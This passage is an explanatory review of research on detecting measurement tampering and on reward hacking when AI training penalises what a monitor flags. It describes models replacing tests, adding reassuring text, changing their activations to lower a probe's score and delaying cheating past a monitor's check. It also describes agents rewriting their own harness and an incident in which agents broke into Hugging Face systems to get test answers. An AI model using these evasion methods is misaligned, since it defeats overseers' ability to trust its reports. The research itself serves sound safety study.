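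The detection methods start with a model trained to predict the measurements, and most then train a probe on its activations. One method trains the probe on examples where the measurements disagree. If a system tries to tamper with two cameras but succeeds with only one, their pictures conflict, and features common to such failed attempts may also appear when tampering succeeds completely. Another method first removes the information about whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe on the simple examples in the hope that it will learn to detect the true outcome instead.

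On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple baselines. In the paper's results section, they fall clearly short of a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in its summary table they nearly match it. On the stories, the probe that learned from disagreements did best but was far from perfect, and some baselines tended to rank fakes above real successes. That probe also helped somewhat with text properties. No method significantly improved on the baselines for programs, the dataset that most resembles everyday work.

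Tampering may be hard to detect in programs because an honest mistake often makes a program fail some tests and pass others, so disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering. But in the vault, the shine, the hardness and the name of the contents should all change together if the diamond is gone. Extra channels therefore help most against tampering when an honest failure would affect all of them.

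The researchers wrote the tampering into these datasets themselves, and no system was trying to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues left training under pressure to evade the detectors for future work.

### Training against a monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) applied such pressure in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. They mention that it has been suggested as an explanation for a recent incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

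In the main experiment, a small language model was trained on programming problems, with a loophole left open that let it replace the tests. A monitor looked for this cheating, and training penalised whatever it flagged. The monitor was either a probe or a larger language model that read the answers. Each version of the experiment was run ten times, and with either monitor, most runs still ended with a model that cheated.

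The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating every time. With the 90% monitor, honest attempts earned more than cheating, about 1.25 points on average compared with 0.8.

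During training, the model gradually came to exploit the real monitors' weaknesses. When the monitor was a language model that read the answers, cheating programs more often came with reassuring text, and 29% had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, the trained model first settled on forms of cheating that the probe already scored as harmless. Later, the trained model's activations also changed in ways that lowered the probe's score.

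Wong and colleagues trained a better-targeted probe on cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs, the model neither cheated nor changed its activations to suit the probe. In seven new runs, the probe also suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. This result is more worrying than the original probe's, because an operator looking only at the model's good behaviour would not notice that the probe was becoming less reliable.

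Penalties can still be worthwhile. In two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing biographies, some improved monitors reduced cheating to its level before training. But penalties also make the monitor's readings weaker evidence of success. The same applies to written reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalising suspicious reasoning led models to disguise it.

### What a held-out channel preserves

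A held-out channel is one that developers do not use to train the system or to choose between versions of it. Suppose developers test 1,000 versions and keep the one with the highest reading. Each reading is the version's true quality plus an error, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's reading is 4.6 but its true quality is only 2.3, because the selection favoured positive errors as much as high quality. A held-out channel with independent errors would give the winner an average reading of 2.3, which matches its true quality.

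The developers could instead choose the system with the highest average reading across the two channels. They would get a better system, with an average quality of 2.6, but its average reading would be 4.0, and they would have no unused channel to reveal the gap between the two. An extra channel can therefore improve the system or provide an unbiased check on it, but it cannot fully do both.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) shows how much a held-out channel can reveal. Zhou and Tao trained a language model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing code that worked only for that test. Because such cheating takes little thought, the monitor measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, and training penalised settling early. The held-out channel was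 a set of other tests, which did not affect the reward and measured how often the model cheated. One version of the monitor checked the reasoning at five points and the other at a single point.

| Monitor used in training | Typical monitor score afterwards | Cheating according to held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1 | 98% |
| Five points (three runs) | 0 | 16%, 88% and 94% |
| One point (three runs) | 0 | 9%, 13% and 93% |

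The typical (median) score was zero in all six monitored runs, so someone who saw only that score would have thought the training had worked equally well each time. In the runs with the most cheating, the model had learned to begin with general planning and filler, which delayed the cheating answer until after the monitor's check. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random starting conditions. Three runs per monitor are too few to tell which version works better, but they do show that a median of zero can accompany very different behaviour.

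Zhou and Tao also trained against a probe, whose score stayed near zero while the model cheated in 95% to 97% of its answers. The probe missed the cheating because of a setup mistake. They had tested it at the end of the program, but the training software read it at a later point in the text, where it gave almost no signal. The held-out tests also exposed this mistake, although nobody had designed them to look for it.

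A held-out channel loses its independence if developers keep acting on its results. If they discard every version that fails the held-out tests and train another, they are selecting for versions that pass, including any that pass for the wrong reasons. Checking the results occasionally does little damage, but after many rounds the developers need new tests. Replacing the tests does not help if the system can alter the software that runs them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that rewrite their own harness, the software around the model that includes its tools and checks. Later versions inherit these changes, so tampering can accumulate. A held-out channel for such an agent has to run on software and equipment that the agent cannot change.
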